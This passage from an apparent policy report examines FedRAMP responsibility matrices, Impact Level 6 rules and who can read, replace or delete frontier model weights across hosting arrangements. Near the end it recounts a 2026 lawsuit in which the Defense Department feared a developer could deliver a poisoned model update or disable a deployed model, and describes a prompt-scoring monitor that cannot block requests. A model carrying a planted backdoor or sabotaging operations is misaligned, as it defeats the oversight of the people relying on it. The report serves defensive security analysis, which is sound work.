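| Incident response (IR) | 24 | 1 |
| Risk assessment (RA) | 13 | 1 |
| System and services acquisition (SA) | 25 | 1 |
| Seven other families | 95 | 0 |
| Total | 409 | 85 |

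More than half of the agency's listed duties concern who may log in and what they may do. The table doesn't separate shared controls from those the agency carries out alone, or divide the other 324 controls between Databricks and AWS, so a full count by class would need the complete workbook.

Leaving out a control doesn't release the agency from it, either. The seven families with no entries include assessment and authorization, which contains CA-6, the control that covers the agency's own ATO. They also include personnel security, where the agency has to screen its own employees because Databricks can't.

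The agency is a direct customer of AWS as well as an indirect one through Databricks, because Databricks makes the agency responsible for networking in "their AWS account" and for its own agreements with AWS on disaster recovery. The agency therefore needs to read AWS's matrix alongside Databricks'.

### Common sorting errors

The most common error is probably mistaking a shared control for an inherited one. Continuum GRC's *Using Your MSP to FedRAMP Authorization Time Through Control Inheritance*, a vendor's article, calls underestimating one's part of a shared control one of the most common sources of findings late in an assessment. The error is visible in the plans when a control is marked "inherited" in the agency's but has a "Customer Responsibility" heading in the provider's. In operation, the sign might be an empty storage bucket, because the agency never turned on delivery of the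 logs it was supposed to read.

Databricks' table could cause this mistake. In its text, Databricks tells customers to configure their sign-on system to disable inactive accounts, but the matching control, AC-2(3), is missing from the column of control numbers. Someone who sorts by the numbers alone would leave AC-2(3) to Databricks. The full workbook may well list it, but it is safer to read the description of each duty and look up the control it satisfies.

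A related error occurs when each side assigns a duty to the other. Suppose the agency receives Databricks' audit logs in its own storage. The table assigns the agency AU-4 (log storage capacity) but omits AU-11 (log retention). The agency might take the omission to mean that Databricks keeps the logs, while Databricks might consider the delivered logs the agency's responsibility. Nobody would then set a retention period, and the gap might stay hidden until an investigator asked for last year's records. A reviewer can find it sooner by checking whether the two plans assign the same duty to the other party and by asking for evidence that each part is being done.

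FedRAMP has removed most of its preset parameter values, which makes such gaps more likely. AC-2(3) now leaves the permitted period of inactivity to the "organization", which could mean any of the three organizations in a three-layer chain. FedRAMP made the change because almost no provider tried to do better than the preset values, so the minimum had become a ceiling. A matrix should now state whose value applies to which accounts.

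An agency can also use a service outside its authorized scope, where there are no controls to inherit. In *FedRAMP Class D (formerly High)*, Databricks lists its features for the GovCloud region, with a check mark for serving custom models but none for the AI Playground, a place to try out models. Databricks warns that some features may appear as available before their release, and that text typed into fields such as workspace names, job names and tags may leave the compliance boundary. It makes the customer solely responsible for keeping sensitive information out of those fields. An analyst who names a job after a confidential procurement could therefore move agency information out of scope without changing any settings.

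An agency can find this kind of error by comparing its bill or inventory with the provider's list of certified services. Since November 10, the Marketplace has shown a description and an availability date for each service. Reviewers can run a similar check on the provider. FedRAMP's proposal for screening packages, *RFC-0003 Review Initiation Checks (RICs)*, included having providers compare their inventory, vulnerability scans, boundary diagram and security plan, because a component that appears in only one of them is probably out of scope or undocumented.

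Finally, the matrix may be older than the service it describes. Databricks dated its public table October 7, 2024, more than four months before the certification date it now gives for the service. The table tells customers to enable the compliance security profile, a set of stricter defaults, but according to the current page, Databricks now enables that profile on every GovCloud workspace. That change favors the customer, but a later one could do the opposite. Elevate advises checking every row against the current matrix for the specific services in use. At the initial application, FedRAMP requires a Class D applicant to have a package it has verified within the past seven days and an independent assessment no more than three months old. After that, the agency should compare the version and date on its copy of the matrix with those in the provider's current package, and do so again whenever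 it starts using a new feature.

### What outsiders can't see

Most matrices are available only on request or under a nondisclosure agreement. Databricks releases its full workbook to US government agencies that request it through FedRAMP. *FedRAMP Moderate Inheritance for CMMC Level 2*, a post on the personal blog grc-eng.pages.dev, lists the portals where the large clouds keep theirs, such as AWS Artifact. Customers generally need an account for these portals and often have to accept a nondisclosure agreement before downloading sensitive documents. Cloud.gov, a platform the government runs, is an exception. *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021) explains that cloud.gov posted a spreadsheet showing whether it, the customer or both handle each control. The spreadsheet covers only Low and Moderate.

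Outsiders therefore can't count how many of the 409 controls a cloud service that hosts a frontier model carries out itself, shares, or leaves to the agency. They also can't check whether an application vendor has copied the host's rows correctly, or whether each has left the same duty to the other. The new rules may help a little, since FedRAMP recommends that providers publish their Secure Configuration Guides. The public would learn more about administrative settings from these guides, but little about who can read a file in storage.

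A developer whose model runs in another company's cloud under an application vendor's certification can't use the request form because it isn't a government agency. Unless a contract gives it access, it may never see the matrix that assigns responsibility for protecting its weights.

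## Add what Impact Level 6 requires

If a military command wants the model that summarizes its procurement files to read Secret ones too, its cloud host needs a second cloud, separate from its government region. The Defense Department has to authorize that cloud before the command can authorize its own system. The matrix from the FedRAMP package is still a good first draft, but Level 6 adds duties to it and moves some existing ones from the developer to the host or the agency.

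DISA used to publish a single cloud guide. By June 2024, it had separate guides for providers and mission owners (ExecutiveGov, 2024). The provider guide covers the cloud itself, and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) covers what the agency builds and manages on it. The January 2025 editions are inconsistent in a few places, so anyone copying requirements into a matrix should read both.

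### The added controls

Level 6 adds CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, to the FedRAMP High baseline. It does for classified and other national security systems what FIPS 199 and the NIST baselines do for civilian ones, but it keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. DISA assesses Level 6 clouds at high confidentiality and high integrity. Mission owners who need more availability than FedRAMP's baseline provides have to negotiate it in the contract.

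CNSSI 1253 has a classified information overlay, a set of extra controls and changed values for systems that hold classified data. Where the overlay's values differ from DISA's, the overlay's values apply. The host implements some of the overlay's controls, and the mission owner implements the rest.

DISA's table of additions and adjusted values lists 26 controls for Level 6, plus SC-46 for systems that pass data between networks of different classification. Only MA-5(2), MA-5(3) and MA-5(4) apply to Level 6 alone. They deal with the clearances and nationality of people who maintain classified systems. DISA warns that the table is incomplete and that the overlay changes other controls, so a reviewer needs the overlay itself to draw up a full matrix.

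The department also fills in some of the values that FedRAMP now leaves to providers. Under AC-7, for example, an administrator's account that uses a Secret-network token must lock after five failed logins, and another administrator has to unlock it. The two guides conflict on PS-4, which covers people's access when they leave. The provider guide lets the host use FedRAMP's value, while the mission owner guide calls for the department's. FedRAMP may no longer have a value for PS-4, so the mission owner should put the department's value in the contract.

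### From sponsorship to an authority to operate

For a commercial cloud outside military premises, the authorization runs roughly in this order:

1. A Defense Department component sponsors the cloud service.
2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears the company and its facility for classified work.
3. A FedRAMP-recognized assessor tests the service against the FedRAMP baseline and the department's additions, and can do both at once.
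4. DISA and DCSA jointly validate the assessor's report, and DISA's authorizing official grants a provisional authorization.
5. The mission owner assesses its own part of the system, and its authorizing official reviews all the evidence and issues the ATO.
6. DISA approves the system's connection to SIPRNet, the Secret network.

The second step creates a circular problem for newcomers. DCSA can't clear a facility until the host has a contract with a DD-254, the form that sets out a contract's classified work. But procurement rules normally require a provisional authorization before the award, or evidence that the bidder can obtain one. A host that already runs a cleared facility avoids this problem. A developer that wants to run its own model on the Secret network probably doesn't have a cleared facility, which puts it at a large disadvantage.

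An agreement to supply a model also does not replace these steps. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, it was unclear in May 2026 whether all the companies in the Pentagon's new agreements were fully authorized for classified networks or some were still seeking authorization.

The department handles a cloud in its own data centers differently. The component's assessors examine it, and an ATO signed by the component's official is valid only within that component. For other components to use the cloud, it also needs a provisional authorization.

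### How much FedRAMP evidence counts

DISA reuses documents and test results from FedRAMP's repository and supplements them with tests of DoD's own requirements. A single annual assessment can serve both programs. Unlike at Level 2, however, DISA doesn't treat the FedRAMP result as sufficient. It tells officials to examine other agencies' authorizations carefully, because a civilian agency may have accepted risks that DoD shouldn't.

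DISA gives no percentage for this reuse, and the share probably varies by control. The Level 6 cloud should closely copy the commercial one, so test results on how the software manages accounts or encrypts storage should largely carry over. Results on guards, locks and staff screening probably won't, because the building and staff are different. DISA applies this reasoning to clouds on military premises, where assessors can use the commercial version's authorization to inform the new one but have to repeat parts of the work.

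DISA gave existing Level 6 clouds until the end of 2025 to meet the fifth revision of the NIST control catalog, so a reviewer who receives an older package should ask whether the host has updated it. FedRAMP doesn't list clouds that serve only the Defense Department. Their packages appear in the department's own catalog, which requires a military access card or similar credential, so a developer without one can't look up the cloud that holds its model.

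### Recording inheritance in eMASS

Mission owners generally keep their packages in the Enterprise Mission Assurance Support Service (eMASS), the department's system for managing authorizations. For an inherited control, the mission owner's package can link to the host's entry instead of repeating the evidence. A shared control also needs its own entry in the package, because the link covers only the host's part. The mission owner has to read the host's open findings before relying on the link, because the mission owner's system also inherits the cloud's weaknesses.

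DISA's guides are based on DoD's Risk Management Framework, set out in DODI 8510.01 (2022). In September 2025 the department announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which puts more emphasis on automation and continuous monitoring. Anyone starting an authorization package should ask the authorizing official which process applies.

### Who carries each addition

| Addition | Cloud host | Agency | Other government offices |
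|---|---|---|---|
| Separate infrastructure | Builds and runs it | Selects an authorized service | DISA assesses it |
| Secret network connection | Meets SIPRNet's rules | Registers its system and network traffic | DISA approves the connection |
| Cleared staff | Employs US citizens who can get clearances | Writes clearance needs and funding into the contract | DCSA oversees clearances |
| Cleared company and facility | Maintains both | Awards the contract that starts the process | DCSA grants the facility clearance |
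| Approved cryptography | Uses the required algorithms and tokens | Controls the keys to its stored data | NSA evaluates key services |
| Transfers between networks | Audits traffic | Its authorizing official approves transfers | DISA sets the rules |
| Cyber defense | Reports incidents and fixes flaws | Names and funds a defender | Department defenders monitor; the department may run penetration tests |

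The developer has no column because DISA has no category for developers. A developer has duties only if it also acts as a host, a subcontractor or the agency's contractor.

### Infrastructure and network

A host can keep government and commercial equipment in the same building at lower levels, but Level 6 requires dedicated equipment in a facility approved for classified work, physically separate from non-federal customers. Federal customers can still share that equipment, separated only by software.

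The separation also covers administrators' tools, which may matter more for protecting the weights than the building does. DISA notes that in an ordinary government region, the host's management network may extend worldwide and connect to its corporate network and the internet. An intruder who took over an engineer's laptop could try to reach the model store through those connections. At Level 6, administrators work from a dedicated Secret environment and log in with a hardware token.

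The cloud connects to SIPRNet through an access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring equipment that protects the military's network from the cloud. The firewalls block connections that start in the cloud, apart from authorized exceptions, but allow replies to requests from SIPRNet. This rule doesn't limit how much data the replies can carry. A SIPRNet user with permission to read the model store could presumably download the weights through the access point, unless the host or the agency had set a limit elsewhere.

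Such networks are only partly cut off from the internet. Secret traffic may travel over commercial carriers' lines, and traveling officials may connect over the internet. In both cases DISA requires the Commercial National Security Algorithm suite, NSA's approved set for national security systems. Officials who connect over the internet must also go through approved gateways.

### Staff, company and facility

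Everyone at the host with access to Level 6 systems must be a US citizen. At Levels 4 and 5, permanent residents also qualify. But PS-3(4), the citizenship row that DISA tells mission owners to put in their contracts, allows "US persons" at all three levels, and that term includes permanent residents. The contract should specify citizens, because a mission owner who copies the row asks for less than the host has to provide.

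The host's staff need at least a Secret clearance, which requires a Tier 3 background investigation. Administrators whose work could have governmentwide effects need the deeper Tier 5 investigation. If the host grants access only for a particular task and time, an administrator with a Tier 3 investigation can do that work under a supervisor with a Tier 5 investigation. Janitors need a Tier 3 investigation or an escort.

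The company's top managers also need clearances. If the host expects to change owners, it must notify the department six months ahead so that DISA can review the authorization. That rule covers cloud providers, including those whose services the main provider builds on. A developer that only supplies weights isn't a cloud provider, so a foreign investor could presumably buy it without triggering a review of the cloud that runs its model, though other laws might apply.

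### Keys and transfers

At every impact level, DISA wants the mission owner to control the keys to its stored data from their creation to their destruction. An agency that uses the host's key service should choose one that NSA has evaluated, and the evaluation takes at least three months. If the agency stores the weights under its own keys, neither the host's administrators nor the developer can read the stored file. The agency can make that copy unreadable without the host's help by deleting the key, for example when a license ends. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the keys don't protect them in memory.

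DISA also treats department data that military users put in a cloud as the department's property unless the contract provides otherwise. A developer's weights shouldn't count as department data, but the cloud contract is between the host and the government. If the command's staff upload the weights, the developer will want both that contract and its license to identify who owns them.

Model updates must move from an unclassified network to the Secret one, and any crash report the developer wants must move back. An authorizing official must approve transfers to a lower classification level, and someone must monitor them for unauthorized traffic. These transfers may also require a cross-domain solution, which is equipment that inspects and filters what passes between networks of different classification.

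Hosts must give the department 30 days' notice of significant changes, which are those likely to affect the system's security. DISA can revoke an authorization over an unapproved change that affects risk, but it doesn't specify whether new weights count as a significant change. If they do, the Secret copy could run at least a month behind the commercial one, even when the new version fixes a security problem.

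### Defense and incident reports

The department's own testers can run penetration tests, or attempts to break in, on a Level 6 cloud at any time in coordination with the host. Schellman lists this right among the main changes from the older guide. Mission owners must also make sure the host follows the national rules on insider threats, including those on monitoring users' activity.

Level 6 also narrows two of the gaps in FedRAMP's rules. Under FedRAMP, a provider may not have to report the theft of weights to anyone if the thief leaves the agency's data alone. DISA's guide defines an incident more broadly, to include unauthorized access, for any unauthorized purpose, to systems or facilities that store or process government data. Copying weights from a server in the Secret cloud would almost certainly involve such access. The host must then report the incident within an hour of its security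 team judging it reportable. The guide limits the host's response plan to incidents "pertaining to government data", so a host could argue that the plan doesn't cover a storage area that holds only weights. The mission owner can settle this by naming the weights in the plan.

The other gap concerns repairs. DISA requires hosts to deal with high and critical flaws within 30 days and moderate ones within 90. The department's cloud official must agree before the host can accept a flaw or lower its rating. A flaw that exposes only the weights could still get a low rating, but the host can't decide that alone.

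Investigating an incident can also create another copy of the weights. When an incident affects virtual machines that the agency manages, the agency works with its defenders and the host to capture the machines' state, including the contents of memory. A capture from a model server may contain some or all of the weights, in which case the agency should record and protect it like the original.

### What the developer loses sight of

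In a commercial cloud, a developer that serves its own model can patch the serving software, monitor who opens the weights, look for customers trying to copy the model through its answers, and investigate when something seems wrong. At Level 6, each of those tasks requires a US citizen with a clearance, a token and permission to be there. A developer without such people can only deliver the weights. The host then patches the servers it manages, and the agency and its defenders read the logs.

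The developer learns of a theft only if someone tells it. Hosts report Level 6 incidents by SIPRNet email or secure phone or fax, so the report won't reach the developer's inbox. If the details are classified, the host may have no lawful way to share them. A contract can require the host to send a short unclassified notice that an incident has affected the weights, which would at least let the developer check its other copies.

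Clearing a few engineers restores some of this access, but the developer still would not work independently. If an outside contractor changes or manages infrastructure or a platform that the agency already rents, DISA treats the contractor as acting for the mission owner, under the mission owner's rules. The developer's cleared engineer might repair the model store and still be unable to describe the fault to an uncleared manager.

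The move can also leave some of the developer's former duties unassigned. On a platform service, where the agency installs its own applications on the host's system, DISA makes the host responsible for the operating system in one passage and the mission owner responsible for "guest operating systems" in another. It leaves the exact division to the service agreement. If the developer used to patch the servers that run its model, the agreement has to name who patches them now, or the host and the agency may each leave it to the other.

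### What Level 6 gives the weights

Impact Level 6 makes the weights much harder for outsiders to reach. The public can't rent space on the same equipment, attackers lose the usual route through the host's corporate network, and no one may move two terabytes of weights to an unclassified network without an official's approval. In military data centers, the host also can't reuse storage hardware at a lower classification and must sanitize discarded drives to NSA's standard.

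The vetting is valuable because a developer would struggle to reproduce it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending weights against the most capable states, leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement. A Level 6 host has that involvement because its authorization requires it.

A low confidentiality rating for the weights, which an agency might honestly give, also matters less at Impact Level 6. The cloud hosting them has to meet the high confidentiality baseline whatever the rating.

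That baseline still comes from the Secret data, so it offers limited protection against insiders. A clearance means that the government trusts someone with Secret information, but access to a particular document also depends on need-to-know. DISA notes that the host's staff normally don't have need-to-know approval for customers' data, though their duties may let them reach it. Level 6 doesn't require a similar decision about who needs to read the weights. A reviewer could find every control in place and still not know how many administrators can copy the model. Foreign intelligence services recruit people with clearances, and a recruit with access to the model store would already be past most of the defenses that Level 6 adds.

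### Whether the weights become classified

Putting weights on a Secret network doesn't make them classified, because DISA allows Level 6 clouds to hold nonpublic unclassified data alongside Secret data. A developer may also be selling the same model to the public, which would make little sense if the weights were Secret.

The rules on classification support this. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, requires an official with classification authority to decide that information is classified. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of the order's categories, such as military plans or scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. A commercial model's weights probably don't qualify. The developer owns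 them and made them for its customers. The government has a copy, but the order ties control to the agency that originated the information, and no agency originated these weights.

The developer's weights file is unclassified, but the disk that holds it has been part of a Secret system, so the host has to handle the disk as Secret until someone sanitizes it. The developer therefore can't expect to get the disk back or inspect it.

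Unclassified status has a drawback for the developer: if an administrator copied the weights to an office laptop, that might not count as a data spill, which requires immediate reporting and cleanup. DISA defines a spill as the transfer of classified or controlled unclassified information to a system that isn't authorized for it. Removing any file from a Secret system would presumably still prompt an inquiry. The agency may be able to solve this by treating its copy of the weights as controlled unclassified information, if rules on contractors' proprietary information require it to safeguard the file. That status wouldn't cover the copies in the developer's own systems, which didn't come from the government.

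The agency should treat weights fine-tuned on Secret files as Secret, because they may contain memorized passages. If the fine-tuning changes are stored in a separate file, only that file needs the Secret marking. A developer without cleared staff can't take the fine-tuned model back for testing, even if the agency asks it to diagnose wrong answers.

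## Fit the division to the hosting arrangement

An agency can buy the same model in several ways, and who holds the weights differs with each. Whoever draws up the division should find out which company runs the servers that hold the weights, and how the developer is related to that company, before copying rows from another company's matrix.

| Arrangement | Example | Who stores the weights | Who can probably read them | Who can replace them |
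|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host's managed service | Claude and GPT models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff and systems with access to the store | AWS, using files from the developer |
| Application vendor's platform | Claude through Palantir | Palantir or a cloud beneath it | Administrators at whichever company stores them | Palantir on military networks; probably Anthropic in its civilian product |
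| Developer's own certified service | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | OpenAI, possibly on rented infrastructure | OpenAI staff with permission | OpenAI |
| Government or on-site hardware | Gemini on Google's air-gapped cloud | The agency's site | Whoever administers the hardware | The site, using files from the developer |

Companies publish little about who can open a weights file, so the fourth column rests partly on how each service works.

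### A cloud host's managed service

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that offers many developers' models through one interface. If the procurement analyst's agency uses it in GovCloud, AWS runs the model, and the developer takes no part in answering requests.

AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says the copies run in separate deployment accounts, one for each model developer. Each account is a container with its own resources and permissions, and developers can't access it. Requests to the model stay on AWS's network. An answer on AWS's customer forum, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quotes an older description of delivery, in which the developer uploads its model to an escrow account. Under that arrangement, Bedrock can call the model in the escrow account, but the account has no permission to access Bedrock.

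AWS presents this separation as protection for customers' data. It also keeps the developer out of the environment where its weights run, so the developer can't check who has opened the weights file and needs AWS's cooperation to replace an old model. But the separation benefits developers too, because a permissions mistake in one company's account is less likely to expose another company's weights.

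AWS also limits its own staff's access. It announced in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that the software running these models works with "zero operator access". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes this as a data security model with exceptions for particular models. If AWS's operators can't log in to the servers, they can't copy the weights from memory. But the weights are also in storage before a server loads them, and a promise about customers' prompts and answers may not cover that storage, so a reviewer should ask AWS whether it does.

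A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without touching the file, by sending the model many requests and training another model on its answers. A developer that runs its own service can look for customers who do this. On Bedrock, it may have to leave the search to AWS. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require human review of customers' requests, but AWS does the reviewing and doesn't share the content with them. Under another edition, the developers of certain models do receive the data. GovCloud's terms could differ from both, so a developer should check them before relying on either edition.

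AWS approves models for government use one at a time. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced the first approvals at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, which covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), published the next month, said only that the company's newer Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models might follow. OpenAI's GPT models received the same approvals in June 2026.

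An agency that switches to a newer model inside the same service may therefore leave the authorized scope without noticing. AWS's public list, *Amazon Bedrock models*, shows FedRAMP Moderate and High approvals in separate columns. It includes nine Claude models, which have 13 of the 18 possible approvals. It omits the OpenAI and NVIDIA models that AWS announced in June, so a reviewer who can't find a model there should ask AWS before rejecting it.

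Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received approval at the same levels on the same day in May 2025. Meta publishes Llama's weights, while Anthropic keeps Claude's secret, so the approval level evidently doesn't depend on how valuable the weights would be to a thief.

### An application vendor's platform

Claude reaches the government through Palantir in two different ways, and Anthropic has a different role in each.

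On military networks, Palantir is the application vendor. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported the companies' November 2024 announcement that intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude within Palantir's data analysis platform. Anthropic supplies the model, but Palantir decides which model its platform runs. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to the company as saying that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Someone with permission to install a model file can usually copy it too, so the people who make those swaps belong on any list of who can read the weights.

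The other way is Claude for Government, which Anthropic sells to civilian agencies. It runs on FedStart, a program through which Palantir lets other software companies use its certified environment. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), Anthropic signs the contract and sends the bill. It has published its Secure Configuration Guide and requires two people to approve sensitive operations on its side. Anthropic doesn't specify which operations count as sensitive, so an agency should ask whether copying or replacing the weights is one of them.

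This product's certification is hard to find under Anthropic's name. Anthropic's *Claude for government* says the FedRAMP Marketplace lists it under "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services". Palantir's main service has a separate entry, FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, which shows a Class D (High) certification under Rev5 from November 2024.

Palantir's certification doesn't establish where the weights are, either. *Anthropic Joins Palantir's FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*, published by Business Wire, describes a plan to host the application on Google Cloud and draw the model's answers from services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In that design, an analyst's request passes through Anthropic's application on Palantir's platform in Google's data center, and may then go to weights hosted on AWS. Anthropic now describes a dedicated government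 environment inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary. In its July announcement, it says the model runs in "a FedRAMP High authorized environment" but doesn't name the company that operates it. The reviewer needs to know which company that is, because its administrators are the ones who could copy the weights.

### A developer with its own certification

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise and its API to agencies under its own FedRAMP certification, which it obtained at the Moderate level in April 2026. It is therefore the cloud provider as well as the developer. An agency can review the service's assessment scope and the division of duties in OpenAI's online portal.

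In this arrangement, the company that would lose most from a theft also writes the matrix. OpenAI can decide which employees may open the weights, read the logs of who did, and replace the model when it finds a flaw. If it rents data centers, it inherits the owner's guards and locks. Its April announcement doesn't name an infrastructure host, so the agency should look for one in the package, because the host's administrators might be able to reach the disks.

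Anthropic doesn't have an equivalent yet. It is seeking FedRAMP Moderate for Claude Enterprise, which the Marketplace lists as "in process", but Anthropic gives no date. The API that Anthropic runs itself has no FedRAMP authorization, even when it is billed through AWS as "Claude Platform on AWS". "Claude in Amazon Bedrock" is the AWS service with the government approvals. An agency that confuses the two could choose the wrong matrix and an unauthorized service.

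Wording causes a similar problem. Anthropic describes models as "software components, not cloud services", so the certification belongs to the environment around the model, but people often speak as if the model itself were certified. For instance, a federal court wrote in August 2026 that the government had "granted Claude authorization" for High workloads in June 2025. A reviewer should read such a statement as approval for AWS to offer particular Claude models on Bedrock.

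Agencies that need a higher authorization level than the developer's own service has must get the model from another provider. OpenAI's service is certified at Moderate, so an agency with High data would use OpenAI's models on Bedrock, where AWS gives developers no access to the deployment accounts. Claude at Impact Level 6 also runs on Bedrock, in AWS's Secret region. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore tend to lose visibility into their weights as the government's data becomes more sensitive. Google has an advantage here because it trains Gemini and also runs a cloud with High authorization.

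### Government or on-site hardware

Google sells a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, that runs on hardware at the customer's site with no connection to the internet or Google's network. Google has offered Gemini models on that hardware since 2025. National laboratories can also run models on their own machines. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

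When the weights are installed on agency systems, they sit in a building the government controls, on machines its employees or contractors administer. The developer can still monitor the weights if its own staff run the machines. Otherwise, it depends on its license and on whatever the agency chooses to report. Because FedRAMP generally doesn't cover software installed on agency systems, the agency's own ATO has to establish who may open the weights, how many backups exist and who deletes them when the license ends.

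An air gap stops an outsider from copying the weights over the internet, but it does little to stop an administrator from copying the two terabytes onto a portable drive. Rules on removable media therefore matter more here than network monitoring.

Some on-site hardware is also mobile. Edge devices, which run a model where people use it, could include a computer in a vehicle or drone, and an enemy could capture one with the weights inside. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out edge devices for the company's classified work. The rule is meant to keep OpenAI's models out of autonomous weapons, but it also keeps the weights off equipment at risk of capture.

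### The developer's missing column

A customer responsibility matrix has two roles, provider and customer, and both exist at each layer when one cloud service builds on another.

The developer of a model on Bedrock fits neither place. It is a supplier to AWS, like a disk drive manufacturer. The drive maker doesn't need a column because it has no further stake in a drive after selling it, but the developer still owns the weights after delivering them and bears most of the loss if someone steals them.

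NIST's catalog has controls for suppliers, mainly in its supply chain risk management family (SR), but they chiefly protect the buyer. Under them, AWS would check where a component came from and whether anyone had tampered with it. For a model, that means checking whether the developer delivered the weights it promised. AWS could do all of this well and still give too many of its own engineers permission to copy the weights.

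A company can have a column in one matrix and not appear in another. In Claude for Government, Anthropic is the application vendor, so the agency can expect a list of what Anthropic does. If the application gets its answers from Bedrock, AWS's matrix covers the weights, and Anthropic is only a supplier there. In that case, an agency that read Anthropic's part could easily conclude that Anthropic was protecting the weights, when AWS was.

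The developer's protection therefore has to come from its contract with the host, which the agency may never see. The host may also have a financial reason to be careful. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, Anthropic disclosed that AWS and Google were the only publicly held companies that owned 10 percent or more of its stock. Both would lose money if a theft damaged Anthropic. But a shareholding isn't a control, and an assessor can't test it. The example matrix in the next section has to include rows for the contract's protections, which the agency might not see otherwise.

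### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

Companies and agencies rarely discuss what a developer can do to a model on a classified network, but a 2026 lawsuit put some of that information on the public record.

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems. One of the main factual questions in the case was whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery.

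The government's answer changed over time. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the changes:

- On March 2, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behavior during military operations. He described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party".
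- On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.
- By March 24, Michael was discussing only the risk in model updates.
- In its later filings, the department said that access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". It feared that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements, including one from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. In this account, Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a prime contractor and has no access after that. It can't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the department test before approving. Anthropic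 doesn't run or supervise those tests.

Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The company's restrictions on use were "a purely contractual limit", in the court's words, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

On August 27, the court found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked access to deployed models, and it ruled that the designation was unlawful. The finding about access rests on Anthropic's evidence, which the government chose not to contest. No independent expert inspected the systems. But the government runs those networks and had strong reason to present any evidence it had of a back door, so its choice not to contest the point carries considerable weight.

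On September 25, a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result, voting two to one to uphold a separate designation that the department had made under another statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the defense secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

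The two decisions may not conflict on the facts. A developer can train the next version of a model to behave differently, even if it can't change the copy already in use. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the appeals judges at the May hearing concentrated on the "black box" nature of Anthropic's technology, a concern that applies before delivery as much as after it.

The litigation was about sabotage, but the evidence is also relevant to theft. A developer that can't reach its model can't see who copies the weights or disable a server that an intruder has taken over. Anthropic had no access to the deployed models, even though the department had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A clearance allows a developer to do classified work, but the hosting arrangement determines whether that work includes protecting the weights.

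Testing involves more people, but they do not necessarily need access to the weights. The cloud providers and the department evaluate each new model by sending it prompts and examining the answers, so a matrix can give testers access only to the running model.

Few people consider removal when they install a model. In March, the department ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, although the district court soon blocked the order. Anthropic's chief executive had offered to help with a transition, but a company without access to the servers can't confirm that an administrator has deleted every copy of the model, including backups. It would have to rely on a written statement from the host, and the contract needs to require one.

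### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on February 27, the day the government moved against Anthropic, and described it publicly the next day. OpenAI says its models will run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates. That software includes classifiers, which OpenAI can update, to screen requests and answers for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers will also take part.

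If the department carries out these terms as OpenAI describes them, OpenAI will have much more access to its deployed models than Anthropic had, because it will run software next to the model and some of its employees could enter the environment. OpenAI also criticized other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court's description of Anthropic's restrictions as purely contractual supports that criticism, at least for Claude Gov.

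The published terms give the weights less protection. The contract language that OpenAI quotes covers how the government may use the models. OpenAI describes the cloud-only rule and the cleared staff without quoting the clauses behind them. None of the published text covers who may read the weights, who must tell OpenAI about a theft, or who deletes the files when the agreement ends. Unreleased parts of the contract may settle these points. A reviewer should ask to see those parts, because an engineer who maintains the safety software may not have permission to read the storage logs.

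Giving the developer more access also adds risk. Every cleared employee who can reach the weights gives foreign intelligence services another person to recruit, and the channel that delivers updated classifiers is another path into the system. The department's complaint about Anthropic was that a developer might use such a path to interfere with military work.

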